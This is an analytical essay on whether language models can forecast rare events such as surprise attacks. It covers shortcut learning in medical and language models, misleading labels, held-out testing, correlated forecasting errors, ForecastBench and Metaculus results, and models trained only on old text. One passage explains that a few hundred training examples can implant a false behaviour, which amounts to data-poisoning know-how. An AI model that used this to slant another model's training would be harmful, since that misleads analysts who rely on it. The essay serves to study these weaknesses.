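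During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers created a similar problem by accident. Several teams had reported models that could detect the disease in chest X-rays. To see how such models worked, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained their own in the same way. The 408 images of infected patients came from scientific publications and websites, while the 112,120 images of other patients came from a single American hospital, so any difference between the sources also separated the infected patients from the rest.

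The models did well on new images from the same sources, but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from Valencia, Spain. DeGrave and colleagues then looked for the cues the models relied on. One was the small marker that labels the left or right side of the body, because its style differed between the sources. When the researchers swapped the markers of an infected and an uninfected patient, the models' estimates shifted with the markers, and the shift was larger than when the researchers swapped random patches of the same size.

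They also checked for a concept shift. Images in publications might show unusually clear signs of disease, so "infected" could have meant something different in the two collections. But the drop remained when they counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it, which left shortcuts as the best explanation.

An intelligence agency could easily create the same problem in its training data. It might take its attack cases from commissions of inquiry, which collect every relevant document in order, and its quiet cases from daily reporting. A model could then tell the two apart by the length of the file. Just before a real attack, there would be no inquiry yet, so the file would look like the quiet ones and the model could mistake it for one.

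Epic Systems, an American health-records company, sold hospitals a model that is used daily to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. University of Michigan researchers tested it on adults admitted to their own hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. According to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the model scored 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, well below Epic's own figure. About 70 of every 1,000 patients had sepsis. The model raised alerts for 180 of every 1,000 patients but missed two-thirds of the 70 who had sepsis.

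Part of the problem was that Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, which are only a proxy for the condition, according to University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Another likely reason, according to a later study, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), is that the model used antibiotics as a predictor. Doctors prescribe antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so the model's predictions partly reflected what doctors already suspected. An intelligence model that used the agency's own alert level as evidence would have the same weakness, because it would look accurate whenever the analysts were right but add nothing when they were wrong.

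The sepsis model's performance also depended on which hospital used it. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests of the first version produced scores from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. These are differences in how common sepsis is, p(y), and in the mix of patients, p(x), and neither involves an opponent.

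Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust to their own patients. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, where it scored between 0.82 and 0.92. At a setting that caught 60 per cent of sepsis cases, between 13 and 26 per cent of the patients it flagged had sepsis. This improvement was possible because sepsis is common in hospitals, with 7,401 cases recorded at the four systems in a couple of years. Even so, more than 100 organisations were still using the original version in August 2025.

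### Do larger and newer models still take shortcuts?

The networks in these older studies each learned one narrow task. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 mostly show that large language models still rely on shortcuts, even though they have processed far more text, including plenty about shortcuts. However, newer models have already replaced many of the models tested.

Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, searched the leading models of late 2025 for behaviour mistakenly triggered by ordinary features of a question. When asked whether 5+8=13, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered that this was incorrect and the correct answer was 5+8=13. It had the right sum, but something about the form of the question triggered a contradiction. The researchers found misfires of some kind in every model they examined, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 and Grok 4.1.

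To find out why models learn the wrong cue, researchers studied Tülu 3, a model whose developers have published all of its training data. About 250 of its roughly 940,000 training examples taught it to correct questions that name the wrong inventor, such as when James Watt invented the airplane. The model learned to reject questions that name the right inventor too, and denied that Benjamin Franklin had invented the lightning rod. The small number of examples is worrying for an intelligence agency. If 250 can teach a model to contradict a fact that probably appeared many times in its training, a few thousand reports that dismiss military exercises as routine might have a large effect on a model's answers about exercises.

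Making a model larger does not reliably stop it from following the wrong cue. Tülu 3 comes in versions with 8, 70 and 405 billion weights, all trained on the same examples. The smallest followed the accidental cues most consistently, but the largest clearly followed them too. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) compared 194 models that match images with text. Bigger models were clearly better at ordinary image recognition, with a rank correlation of 0.68 between size and performance, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation fell to 0.48 for the worst-performing group when one cue was misleading, and to 0.05 when two were.

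The two cues came from a set of pictures of cars, in which country cars usually appeared on country backgrounds next to something like a cow. Three models with similar scores on ordinary images, between 83 and 85 per cent, scored 86.4, 73.6 and 31.2 per cent on the worst group of cars. An agency that chose among them by their scores on ordinary images couldn't tell how well its choice would do on that group. The largest of the 194 models had only 3.6 billion weights, so the study provides little evidence about today's biggest systems.

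**Better data** helps more. Sarridis and colleagues compared models trained on roughly two billion images. Those trained on a carefully selected set scored 78.7 per cent on the group of cars they handled worst, against 54.1 per cent for those trained on an unfiltered set. Murray and colleagues reduced Tülu 3's false denials by adding examples in which the model confirmed true inventions. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested models on 124 misleading patterns found in real pictures. Further training on varied artificial examples helped the models with patterns they had not seen, but made them somewhat worse overall. An agency would find this remedy hard to copy because it most needs examples of disguised attacks that its analysts recognised, and it may have hardly any.

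Training by reward does not reliably remove shortcuts. In Tülu 3, it strengthened some and weakened others, but generally did not eliminate them. It can also create new ones. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) describes agents that learned to search the web for factual questions and to run code for mathematics. During training, the factual questions came with an irrelevant pair of formatting tags. When researchers added the tags to a mathematics problem, the agent searched the web.

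**Longer reasoning** has mixed effects. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) asked models to predict students' grades from facts about their lives. Study hours were the strongest predictor, with a correlation of 0.73. Claude Opus 4 relied mainly on study hours when it reasoned briefly. As it reasoned longer, it gave more weight to sleep and stress, which sound relevant but predicted grades much less well. Some other models showed no clear trend, and one improved. Giving the models 8 or 16 examples, each with a student's actual grade, largely corrected the error.

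Gema and colleagues also disguised trivial questions as famous puzzles. In one, the prompt included the chance that two people in a room share a birthday, then asked how many rooms there were. The answer was one, but models often recognised the birthday paradox and started on its complicated solution. A model that has processed hundreds of accounts of October 1973 could similarly raise a false alarm over any military exercise that resembles Egypt's.

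### When the examples contradict the model's expectations

A concept shift is especially hard for a model that already has firm expectations. Kaufmann, Neubürger and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The CRISTAL Method* with 200 invented companies, each categorised as "high growth", "stable" or a "time-bomb". Each company had indicators such as revenue growth and quality of management. The models saw some companies with their correct categories, then classified others. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, was right 66 per cent of the time after one example and 57 per cent after 20.

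The researchers then swapped two of the labels, so that companies with excellent indicators were labelled "time-bombs" and companies in deep trouble were labelled "high growth". A reader relying only on the examples would have found the task no harder. GPT-4o's accuracy fell to about 40 per cent, no better than chance. Always answering "stable" would have scored 49 per cent, because 98 of the 200 companies were stable.

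Kaufmann and colleagues conclude that the model kept relying on its biases instead of the data. That is plausible, but its accuracy could also have fallen to chance because the contradiction confused it. Even before the swap, GPT-4o was learning little from the examples, since its accuracy fell as the number of examples rose. The only other model in the swap test, a version of DeepSeek-R1, had already been mostly close to chance. The researchers were also comparing these models with their own system.

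Other experiments with reversed labels are more hopeful. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) found that every model it tested could learn reversed labels from examples, at least when the answer depended on the text it was given. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), a model learned to reverse its judgements of financial news, but needed many more examples than it did to adopt a new persona. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), only about 52 per cent of small models' answers followed the reversed labels. It seems that models can often give up an expectation if they see enough contrary cases, but an agency may not have enough of them.

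In an artificial world, researchers can calculate how many cases are enough. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, trained small language models on a game in which a key opens a chest. The key normally works 80 per cent of the time, but in a fraction ν of games the lock has changed and the key never works. After k failures, the chance that the lock has changed is

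π(k) = ν / (ν + (1 − ν) · 0.2ᵏ)

If ν is 5 per cent, the chance is 21 per cent after one failure, 57 per cent after two and 87 per cent after three. The best policy is to try the key twice and then switch to another tool. A player loses little by trying a key twice, but an agency that waited for its theory to fail twice could suffer two surprise attacks.

The models switched tools about as often as the players in the games they had learned from. Reward training then made them more decisive and usually better, provided they already switched often enough for switching to earn rewards. When the right switch made up 1 in 232 decisions or fewer in the original games, none of 90 training runs learned it. Reward training made the switch even rarer, because the key usually worked and kept earning rewards. With four to eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned it. A model trained on an archive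 in which analysts almost never abandon a theory might have the same difficulty, though these models were tiny and a large one would have seen many changes of mind elsewhere.

### Why a held-out test misses a shared error

Developers usually test a model on held-out data, meaning cases they kept out of training. This shows whether the model has merely memorised its examples. But the held-out cases come from the same collection as the training cases, so the test can't show whether the collection itself is misleading.

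Suppose the neighbour called 950 of 1,000 past exercises "annual", all of them harmless, and the other 50 included all 20 attacks. A model that predicts an attack whenever the word "annual" is missing would catch every attack and raise 30 false alarms, so it would be 97 per cent accurate. If the agency held out 200 of these exercises at random to test the model, they would include about four attacks and six false alarms, and the model would again score about 97 per cent. If the neighbour then started calling its attacks "annual", the model would miss all of them.

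The held-out score estimates how often the model's answer f(x) matches the recorded label y′ under the old distribution, p_old(x, y′). The agency wants to know how often f(x) will match the real outcome y under the new distribution, p_new(x, y). Adding more held-out cases makes the estimate of the first quantity more precise but doesn't show how far it is from the second. Labels copied from the agency's own verdicts would also hide the agency's mistakes, as the previous section showed.

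Testing on data from another source is better, and researchers found the flaws in the X-ray and sepsis models this way. An agency could hold out data from a whole country or decade, or borrow an ally's files. But DeGrave and colleagues warn that some shortcuts work on both sources. For example, their models used the way patients were positioned, which also differed between infected and uninfected patients in Spain. An ally's files would have been a poor check in 1973 for the same reason, because American intelligence had adopted Israel's view that Egypt was holding an exercise.

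Another method is to remove the information a person would need and see whether the model still gets the answer right. If a model can classify exercises after every mention of troops, fuel and aircraft is deleted, it must be relying on something else. It could be using a shortcut, such as the word "annual", or it may have memorised the outcomes of the same cases from its general training data. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) compares these explanations and notes that this test alone cannot distinguish between them.

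### Where the comparison with intelligence is weak

Sagawa and colleagues put each bird on its background themselves, so they knew the right answer for every picture and which cue was misleading. This let them measure accuracy for each combination of bird and background. An agency's archive has no list of misleading cues, and sometimes it doesn't have the right answers either. For example, historians still disagree about whether Israel's alarm in the spring of 1973 was false.

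The experiments may understate the problem for an intelligence agency, because an adversary can learn which cues the agency relies on and avoid them, whereas birds do not change their habitat to fool a classifier. They may also overstate the problem, because the bird network could learn about birds only from labelled pictures, whereas a language model can draw on military history and explain why an army might disguise an attack.

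The small number of cases is a harder problem to fix, and it could easily lead the agency to pick the worse model. With four attacks among the held-out exercises, a model that catches 60 per cent of attacks has a 13 per cent chance of catching all four, and a model that catches 90 per cent has a 34 per cent chance of missing at least one.

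## Do current language models share the blind spots of their sources on world events?

In 2026, researchers tested language models on the war in Ukraine, on conflicts in 22 countries, on hundreds of past questions from a forecasting website, and on a Middle East war that broke out after the models' training had ended. The models often made the same kinds of errors as journalists or human forecasters. This doesn't prove that the errors came from the models' sources, since a surprising event can lead both a model and a journalist to the same mistake. Researchers can find out by comparing the same model with and without the source, as with the disguised attacks in the first section, but only the Ukraine study did this.

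Most of the models in these studies are also well behind the best AI forecasting systems of late 2026, which predict ordinary political and economic events about as well as the best human forecasters do. No one seems to have published a measurement of how well those systems predict rare events, such as surprise attacks.

### English-language news about Ukraine

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if a certain event happens, so a contract's price is an estimate of the event's probability. For *Belief Propagation in LLM World Models*, Khandoga, Kostiuk and colleagues (2026) collected 111 such markets about Ukraine from the trading site Polymarket. Of these, 65 concerned territory, such as whether Russia would control a particular town by a particular date, and 46 concerned diplomacy. On about eight dates for each market, the researchers asked language models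 to predict the price up to a week ahead, which produced about 93,000 predictions.

The researchers varied the information they gave the models. In the simplest version, a model got a description of the market and its recent prices. In another, it also got a price chart, English-language news, a war map and traders' comments. A third version added Ukrainian military sources, including daily reports from the General Staff and posts from 16 Telegram channels. The English collection contained 16,457 articles but no analysis in Ukrainian.

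Three of the models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5-mini, had not learned the outcomes in training. The table shows how many percentage points their week-ahead estimates of Russian gains were above the eventual market price.

| Model | Prices only | English material added | Ukrainian sources added too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.8 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0 | 3.4 | 3.3 |
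| GPT-5-mini | 3.2 | 4.6 | 4.3 |
| Average | 2.0 | 3.4 | 3.2 |

Each row uses the same model and questions, so the added material must have caused the increase from the first column to the second. This is good evidence that models can adopt a slant from documents they are given, which is the retrieval route from the first section. The increase was statistically significant for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5-mini, but not for Gemini 2.5 Flash. News probably accounts for much of the increase, because adding news alone also made all three models less accurate.

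Gemini Pro and Gemini Flash share their training data, but Pro reasons at greater length. The English material shifted Pro's estimates about five times as much as Flash's. This is only one comparison, but it fits the experiment in the previous section, in which longer reasoning led Claude Opus 4 to rely on cues that only sounded relevant.

The effect is small. A shift of 1.4 points turns a 5 per cent estimate into 6.4 per cent, and errors in a consistent direction made up only 2 to 9 per cent of the models' squared error. The Ukrainian sources removed 0.1 to 0.3 points, but they may have offset one slant with another, because they all came from one side of the war and several of the Telegram channels belonged to serving or reserve officers.

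Market prices are also an imperfect yardstick. Only three of the 65 territorial markets ended in "yes", and traders overestimated Russian gains by 3.5 points on average. If that error adds to the models' gap from market prices, the models with English material overestimated them by about seven points. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes a much larger study of about a million forecasting questions and contracts. The study found that crowd forecasts generally matched how often events occurred, but with systematic bias in some highly consequential areas.

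The results are also harder to interpret because 62 of the territorial markets ended in "no", so their prices had to fall towards zero. A model that predicted no change in price would therefore seem slightly biased towards Russia, which could explain part of the first column, though not the increase in the second. The falling prices also weaken one of the paper's most striking results. When English material raised a model's estimate, the change was in the wrong direction 64 to 72 per cent of the time, which Khandoga and colleagues compare with the 50 per cent expected by chance. But when most prices are falling, even random upward changes would be wrong more than half the time.

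The same applies to their control, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, whose training data extended past the outcomes. Its upward changes were also wrong 72 per cent of the time. The researchers take this as evidence that the error comes from the text and not from the model's lack of information about the outcomes, but falling prices could have produced the same figure. The English material made this model's forecasts only slightly worse overall. Its error was 10.4 per cent smaller than a no-change forecast's when it had only prices, and 9.4 per cent smaller with the English material.

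Khandoga and colleagues also searched the models' written reasoning for signs of slanted framing. Phrases such as "if Russia succeeds" appeared 60 times, while "if Ukraine succeeds" never appeared. Some of this imbalance probably comes from the questions, because anyone asked whether Russia will take a town has to consider what happens if it succeeds.

### Countries with a reputation for war

News organisations cover some wars far more than others. Nemkova (2026), in *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, compared English-language news coverage with a database of violent events in 22 countries between 2020 and early 2026. There were about 64 articles per recorded event in Israel and 0.29 in Myanmar. She also asked two models, Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o, whether deaths in a given country would rise more than 30 per cent above their recent level during a 30-day period.

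In the seven countries with the least coverage per event, Llama predicted escalation in all 210 test cases, but it occurred in only 53. In the four with the most coverage (Belarus, Iran, Israel and Poland), GPT-4o never predicted escalation in 120 cases, so it missed all five that occurred, including one in Israel in October 2023. It was still right in 96 per cent of these cases, like the model in the border example that always predicts "no attack". Half of the 120 cases came from Belarus and Poland, where no escalation occurred.

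Nemkova concludes that the models "categorize" conflicts instead of forecasting them. This seems to describe the answers accurately, but the models received only the name of the country and the dates. A person who knew the country was Yemen, but not what had happened there in the past month, would have little reason to answer differently from one month to the next.

Nemkova also tested a simple logistic regression. She scored all the forecasters on a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards catching escalations and penalises false alarms. Over all 660 test cases, the regression scored 0.40, Llama 0.37 and GPT-4o 0.33. A forecaster that always predicted escalation would also score 0.33. The comparison is unfair because the regression received eleven figures about the latest violence, including the number of deaths and whether it was rising. The paper states at one point that the language models had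 all the information the regression had, but its description of the experiment contradicts this.

In a second test, Nemkova gave the models the number of violent events in each of three earlier months, and their overall scores fell to 0.25 and 0.17. This suggests that the models interpreted the event counts badly, but they still lacked the death counts used to define escalation.

The results for individual countries also make it doubtful that a lack of coverage caused the pattern. Llama predicted escalation in all 30 test months for Israel, which had the most coverage per event, and for Ukraine, which had the most articles of any country. GPT-4o did the same for Sudan, Mali and Haiti, which were in the middle group. Both models missed all eight escalations in Lebanon. The models' predictions seem to follow a country's reputation for violence more closely than the amount of news about it.

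A model could well have learned that reputation from the news. But Nemkova acknowledges that she had no access to the models' training data, and she had no version of either model trained on a different mix of news to compare. The errors repeatedly run in one direction, which fits the definition of a blind spot, but the study can't show where they came from.

### When models make the same mistakes

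Analysts may feel reassured when models from different companies agree. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) tested how much reassurance they should take from this. The study put 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus, all settled between 2019 and 2025, to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. A model's error was the probability it gave minus the outcome, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0. For example, if a model gave a 30 per cent chance to an event that happened, its error was −0.7.

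The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. If k forecasters make errors of similar size with a correlation of ρ, averaging them is worth as much as averaging this number of independent forecasters:

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

For three models with a correlation of 0.77, this is 3 / 2.54, or about 1.2 (Spiro estimates 1.3), so the second and third models added very little.

Models' errors can be highly correlated even if the models don't share a bias. Suppose two people estimate the probability of "yes" for a set of questions they know nothing about, and half the answers turn out to be "yes". Each person's estimates are scattered around 50 per cent, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and are unrelated to the other's. Their errors still have a correlation of 0.86, because every "yes" makes both estimates too low and every "no" makes both too high. (The outcomes have a variance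 of 0.25, which both sets of errors share, and each person's estimates add 0.04, so the correlation is 0.25 / 0.29.) A correlation of 0.77 could therefore mostly reflect events that all three models failed to predict.

Spiro contrasts it with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but he takes those figures from earlier research and did not measure them on the same questions. The Metaculus crowd's errors on the 568 questions would have been a better comparison.

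Some of the answers may also have been in the models' training data, a problem known as look-ahead bias. Spiro removed 154 questions that all three models had answered correctly with extreme confidence, and the average correlation barely changed.

To look for the source of the errors, he compared the models with people by topic. The table shows how far each group overestimated the chance of "yes", in percentage points. The human figures come from questions settled before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so people could not have copied their answers from it.

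| Topic | Models | Metaculus crowd |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | 24.9 | 25.0 |
| Society | 16.7 | 13.3 |
| Health | 12.1 | −1.6 |
| Economics | 7.9 | 0.1 |
| Geopolitics | 7.4 | 6.8 |

The two columns have a correlation of 0.87, and Spiro concludes that the models inherited human biases from their training text. That is possible, but the table is weak evidence for it. With only five topics, the correlation narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.053). It falls to 0.55 without technology, which had just 16 of the earlier questions. Shared surprises are a problem here too. If several promising inventions happened to fail, both the models and the crowd would look too optimistic about technology. For questions settled after November 2022, the correlation was −0.28, but there were only 60 of them and the change could be due to chance.

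Spiro also looked for influence in the other direction, from models to people. On 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release, the Metaculus crowd's forecasts moved towards the models' answers. But they also moved towards the truth, and once he accounted for that, the remaining effect was too small to distinguish from zero. A study of this size would probably have missed a small effect. Metaculus users were much more accurate than these models, so they had little reason to copy them.

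On geopolitical questions, the models overestimated the chance that events would happen. This is the opposite of the error in the border example, where analysts kept writing "routine". A general model with this tendency might partly offset an agency's complacency, but it would worsen the problem at an agency that already raises too many alarms.

Models also tend to agree on questions of management. *Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports on a study led by Esade, a business school in Barcelona, that ran 15,000 simulations with seven models, including GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Each time, a model had to choose between two strategies for a company, such as using technology to replace workers or to support them. The models usually favoured the same fashionable option, though their choices should have varied if they had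 based their advice on the details of each case. In many cases, rewording the question or asking for pros and cons did not change this.

The researchers attribute the pattern to the training text, in which words like "augmentation" have more pleasant associations than words like "commoditization". This is plausible, but the experiment as Rogelberg describes it did not test the explanation by changing what the models had read. It also did not measure errors, because there was no record of which strategy would have worked. The fashionable choice may sometimes be right. The experiment is useful for evaluating AI advisors because it found that advice can mention all the particulars of a case without depending on them. An agency could test for this by changing an important fact, such as the number of tanks at the border, and checking whether the advice changes.

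### A war that began after training

On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran. In *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) used the first days of the war to test five models whose training had ended before it began: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Flash, Qwen3.5-35B and Kimi K2.5. They chose 11 moments between 27 February and 6 March and wrote 42 questions about what would happen next. For each moment, the models received only news that 12 outlets had already published.

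The researchers were most interested in the models' reasoning, which they often found strong. The day before the attack, for example, Claude argued that the American build-up was so large that the government could hardly withdraw it without a major concession. GPT-5.4 and Gemini gave more weight to reports of progress in the Geneva talks. Claude's probabilities for that day's three questions were closer to the outcomes than those of the other two models. All three had the same articles, so the news alone did not determine their conclusions.

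Once the war had begun, several models gave reasons not to expect a repeat of June 2025, when Israel and Iran fought for 12 days and Iran's response was restrained. One reason was that Iran's leaders had already survived one American attack and had less to fear from a wider war. This is some evidence against the worry that a model will always treat the next crisis like the last one, at least when the news contains plenty of information about what has changed.

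The models did less well on ambiguous political questions. Li, Li and Zhou scored each answer as 1 minus the gap between the model's probability and the outcome, so answering 50 per cent every time would score 0.50. The average score was 0.79 on questions about oil, gas and shipping, 0.74 on the outbreak of the war, and 0.67 on its spread to other countries and on political signals.

The average score was lowest, at 0.55, for the moment on 3 March, when nine countries were already involved and every model gave a high probability that more would join. Claude scored 0.35, worse than if it had answered 50 per cent to every question. However, that moment had only three questions, and an event that had not happened by the study's cut-off could still have happened later.

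This way of scoring also favours confident answers. If an event really has a 70 per cent chance, a model that answers 70 per cent scores 0.58 on average, while one that answers 100 per cent scores 0.70. The researchers acknowledge that confident models may look better than they are, so the scores are a poor guide to which model is best.

Before the first strikes, all five models predicted a fairly quick resolution. By 6 March, they mostly predicted several more weeks of heavy fighting, and a lasting settlement only after months or years. The paper is dated 18 March, less than three weeks after the war began. That was too early to tell whether forecasts of a few weeks were wrong, so the paper can't show that the models' early optimism was a mistake like Israel's "conception" of 1973. The researchers also did not run the models without the news or compare them with human analysts, so the optimism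 could have come from the articles, the models' training or a reasonable reading of the situation.

### How the best systems compare with the best people

AI forecasting has improved so fast that results for GPT-4o or Llama-3.3 are a poor guide to the best systems of late 2026. ForecastBench, a widely used test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people who have done exceptionally well in forecasting competitions. It uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, so lower is better. An earlier update from the institute, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, reported that superforecasters led the best models by 0.017 points, or about a year of progress at the time. The institute expected the models to catch up around November 2026.

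The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had probably matched superforecasters by July. Cassi AI's system ranked highest, and systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were also statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. ForecastBench includes questions drawn from the same database of violent events that Nemkova used. Systems that can search for current information may therefore do much better than the two models she tested, but the ForecastBench score combines many kinds of questions, so it doesn't measure how well they do on Myanmar.

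Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputed the announcement in *Not So Fast*. It objected that improving AI systems are competing with "a frozen human baseline", because the superforecasters' answers date from 2024. The institute acknowledges the problem and planned a new round with superforecasters for the autumn of 2026.

Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, raised a different objection. For questions taken from prediction markets, ForecastBench gives entrants the current market price, and none of the 527 forecasters it had tested by 11 August had reliably beaten that price. A system can therefore score well by staying close to the price, but it will then repeat the traders' mistakes. On the Ukrainian territorial markets, such a system would have overestimated Russian gains by about 3.5 points.

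Live contests avoid the problem of old human forecasts. In the Metaculus Cup, people and AI systems predict the same events, with about 50 questions each season. People took the top two places in the spring of 2026, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. An AI system won for the first time that summer, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). De Neufville had written a year earlier that AI could not compete with the best forecasters on social and political questions, but in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) he says he now thinks it is close. He works with Preseen, a company that makes one of the leading systems.

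The most recent comparison, from 1 December, is between ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI systems in another Metaculus contest. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals won by 0.26 points per question, a lead far too small to be statistically significant. They had led by about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system.

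Combining more AI systems did not help. A team of all 274 was about 12 points behind the professionals, while a team of the ten best was almost level with them. Weak systems probably lowered the larger team's score, but the result also fits Spiro's finding that several models give little more information than one. Nobody seems to have published how correlated the newest systems' errors are, and the correlation may have changed since GPT-4o.

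Many of the leading contest entries are specialised systems that run searches and combine several forecasts. In November, Alexander estimated in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude were about six months behind these systems. An agency should not assume that an ordinary chatbot forecasts as well as the contest winners.

### Does the skill extend to rare events?

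Alexander, who also writes Astral Codex Ten, thinks AI systems now match or beat the best people on traditional forecasting questions, but that researchers don't yet know how quickly this skill declines on other kinds of questions. In July he noted that there was less evidence about how well AI systems forecast long-term, society-wide and "truly weird" events. A surprise attack can be phrased as an ordinary question ("Will Egypt attack Israel this month?"), but forecasting contests include few questions where the answer is almost always "no" and a rare "yes" would be disastrous.

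Even if they included more, an average score would hardly show who was good at them. In the border example, 30 of 1,000 exercises hide an attack. An advisor that always puts the chance of attack at zero gets a Brier score of 0.0300. Another advisor uses the fuel deliveries to estimate the correct probabilities, 11 per cent after a delivery and 0.8 per cent otherwise, and scores 0.0273. The difference is only 0.0027, about a sixth of the gap that once separated superforecasters from the best models.

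A contest would also need a very large number of questions to measure this difference. If all 50 questions in a Metaculus Cup season were about events with a 3 per cent chance, we would expect only one or two to happen, and there would be about a one in five chance that none did.

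## What can models trained only on old text tell us?

History offers many more surprise attacks to study than forecasting contests do. But if a researcher gave a current model the evidence available on 5 October 1973 and asked whether Egypt would attack Israel, the answer would be useless as a forecast. The model's training text includes many accounts of the war that began the next day, which creates look-ahead bias.

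Look-ahead bias can also hide errors that a model learns from old files. A model trained further on Israel's files might pick up the assumption that Egypt would not attack, yet still give the right answer because its earlier training data covered the attack.

### Telling a model to forget

The easiest way to try to stop a model from using hindsight is to tell it to ignore everything after a certain date. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested this with nine models and 477 forecasting questions. The answers to 201 questions became known before any model's training data ended, and the answers to the other 276 became known after every model's training data had ended. The researchers told the models to use only knowledge from before 2023. If the instruction had worked, the models should have done about equally well on both sets. It closed only 48 per cent of the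 performance gap between the sets, and 33 per cent on politics and geopolitics.

The later questions might have been harder, so the researchers also compared two models on the same questions from the last three months of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data ran to about the end of that year, had a Brier score of 0.136, while GPT-5.1, whose data ended in September, scored 0.204 (lower is better). On questions that were new to both models, GPT-5.1 did slightly better, so DeepSeek's advantage probably came from answers in its training data.

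Reading a model's reasoning is a poor way to catch this. Almost 99 per cent of the explanations from reasoning models did not mention later events, yet these models had a larger gap than the others.

Models have particular trouble ignoring knowledge that bears on a question only indirectly. In *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025), three models ignored later facts about 82.5 per cent of the time when the question asked for them directly, but only 19.2 per cent of the time when a later event affected the answer indirectly. For example, a model answering from what was known in 2018 should give 2020 as the year of the Tokyo Olympics, although the pandemic delayed them until 2021. Two reasoning models succeeded on 48 to 72 per cent of these indirect questions. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) improved the results further with prompts based on recall. But a forecast of war depends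 on many indirect clues, and a model that never mentions October 1973 may still give extra weight to the reports that turned out to matter.

Removing names and dates doesn't solve the problem either. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) notes that subtler cues remain. A model could easily recognise Egypt in 1973 from a description of a country holding a military exercise beside a canal it lost six years earlier.

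### Models that stop at a date

A more reliable remedy is to train a new model only on text written before a fixed date. If the texts are dated correctly, this time-locked model has no later knowledge to unlearn.

Researchers at the University of Zurich have built Ranke-4B, a family of models trained only on old text (described by daily.dev). The training text stops at a different date for each of its five versions, so a historian could ask the 1933 and 1939 versions the same question and compare the answers. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a larger model, Talkie-1930, and a "modern twin" of the same design trained on web pages. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) presents TypewriterLM, whose training text stops just before the First World War.

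| Model | Weights | Training text, in tokens (words or parts of words) | Text ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranke-4B | 4 billion | 80 billion | 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939 or 1946 |
| Talkie-1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion | 1930 |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 54 billion | 1913 |

To check whether a model's knowledge really ends at the intended date, researchers measure how much a description of an event surprises it:

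bits per byte = −log₂ p(text) / length of the text in bytes

Here p(text) is the probability the model gives to the exact wording, and a byte in English text is usually one letter or space. If a model gives a 20-character phrase a probability of about one in a million (2⁻²⁰), the surprise is 1 bit per byte. At about one in a trillion (2⁻⁴⁰), it is 2 bits per byte.

Luo and colleagues measured how hard it was for language models to predict descriptions of 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025, taken from Wikipedia's timelines. TypewriterLM averaged 1.24 bits per byte for events before its training cutoff and 1.60 for later ones, where a higher number means the text was harder to predict. Talkie's average rose from 1.14 to 1.61. Llama-3.1-8B, a modern model, showed no such rise over the twentieth century, so descriptions of later events are not harder to predict in general.

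They also asked the models what each event was and when it happened, leaving out events that a modern model could not identify. The conversational version of Talkie gave the right year and some correct detail for 34.5 per cent of events before its cutoff, compared with 6.2 per cent at best for TypewriterLM. Both scored close to zero on later events. Those low scores are good evidence that little later knowledge leaked into Talkie, but weaker evidence for TypewriterLM, because it could seldom answer questions about its own period either.

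### Surprise is not a forecast
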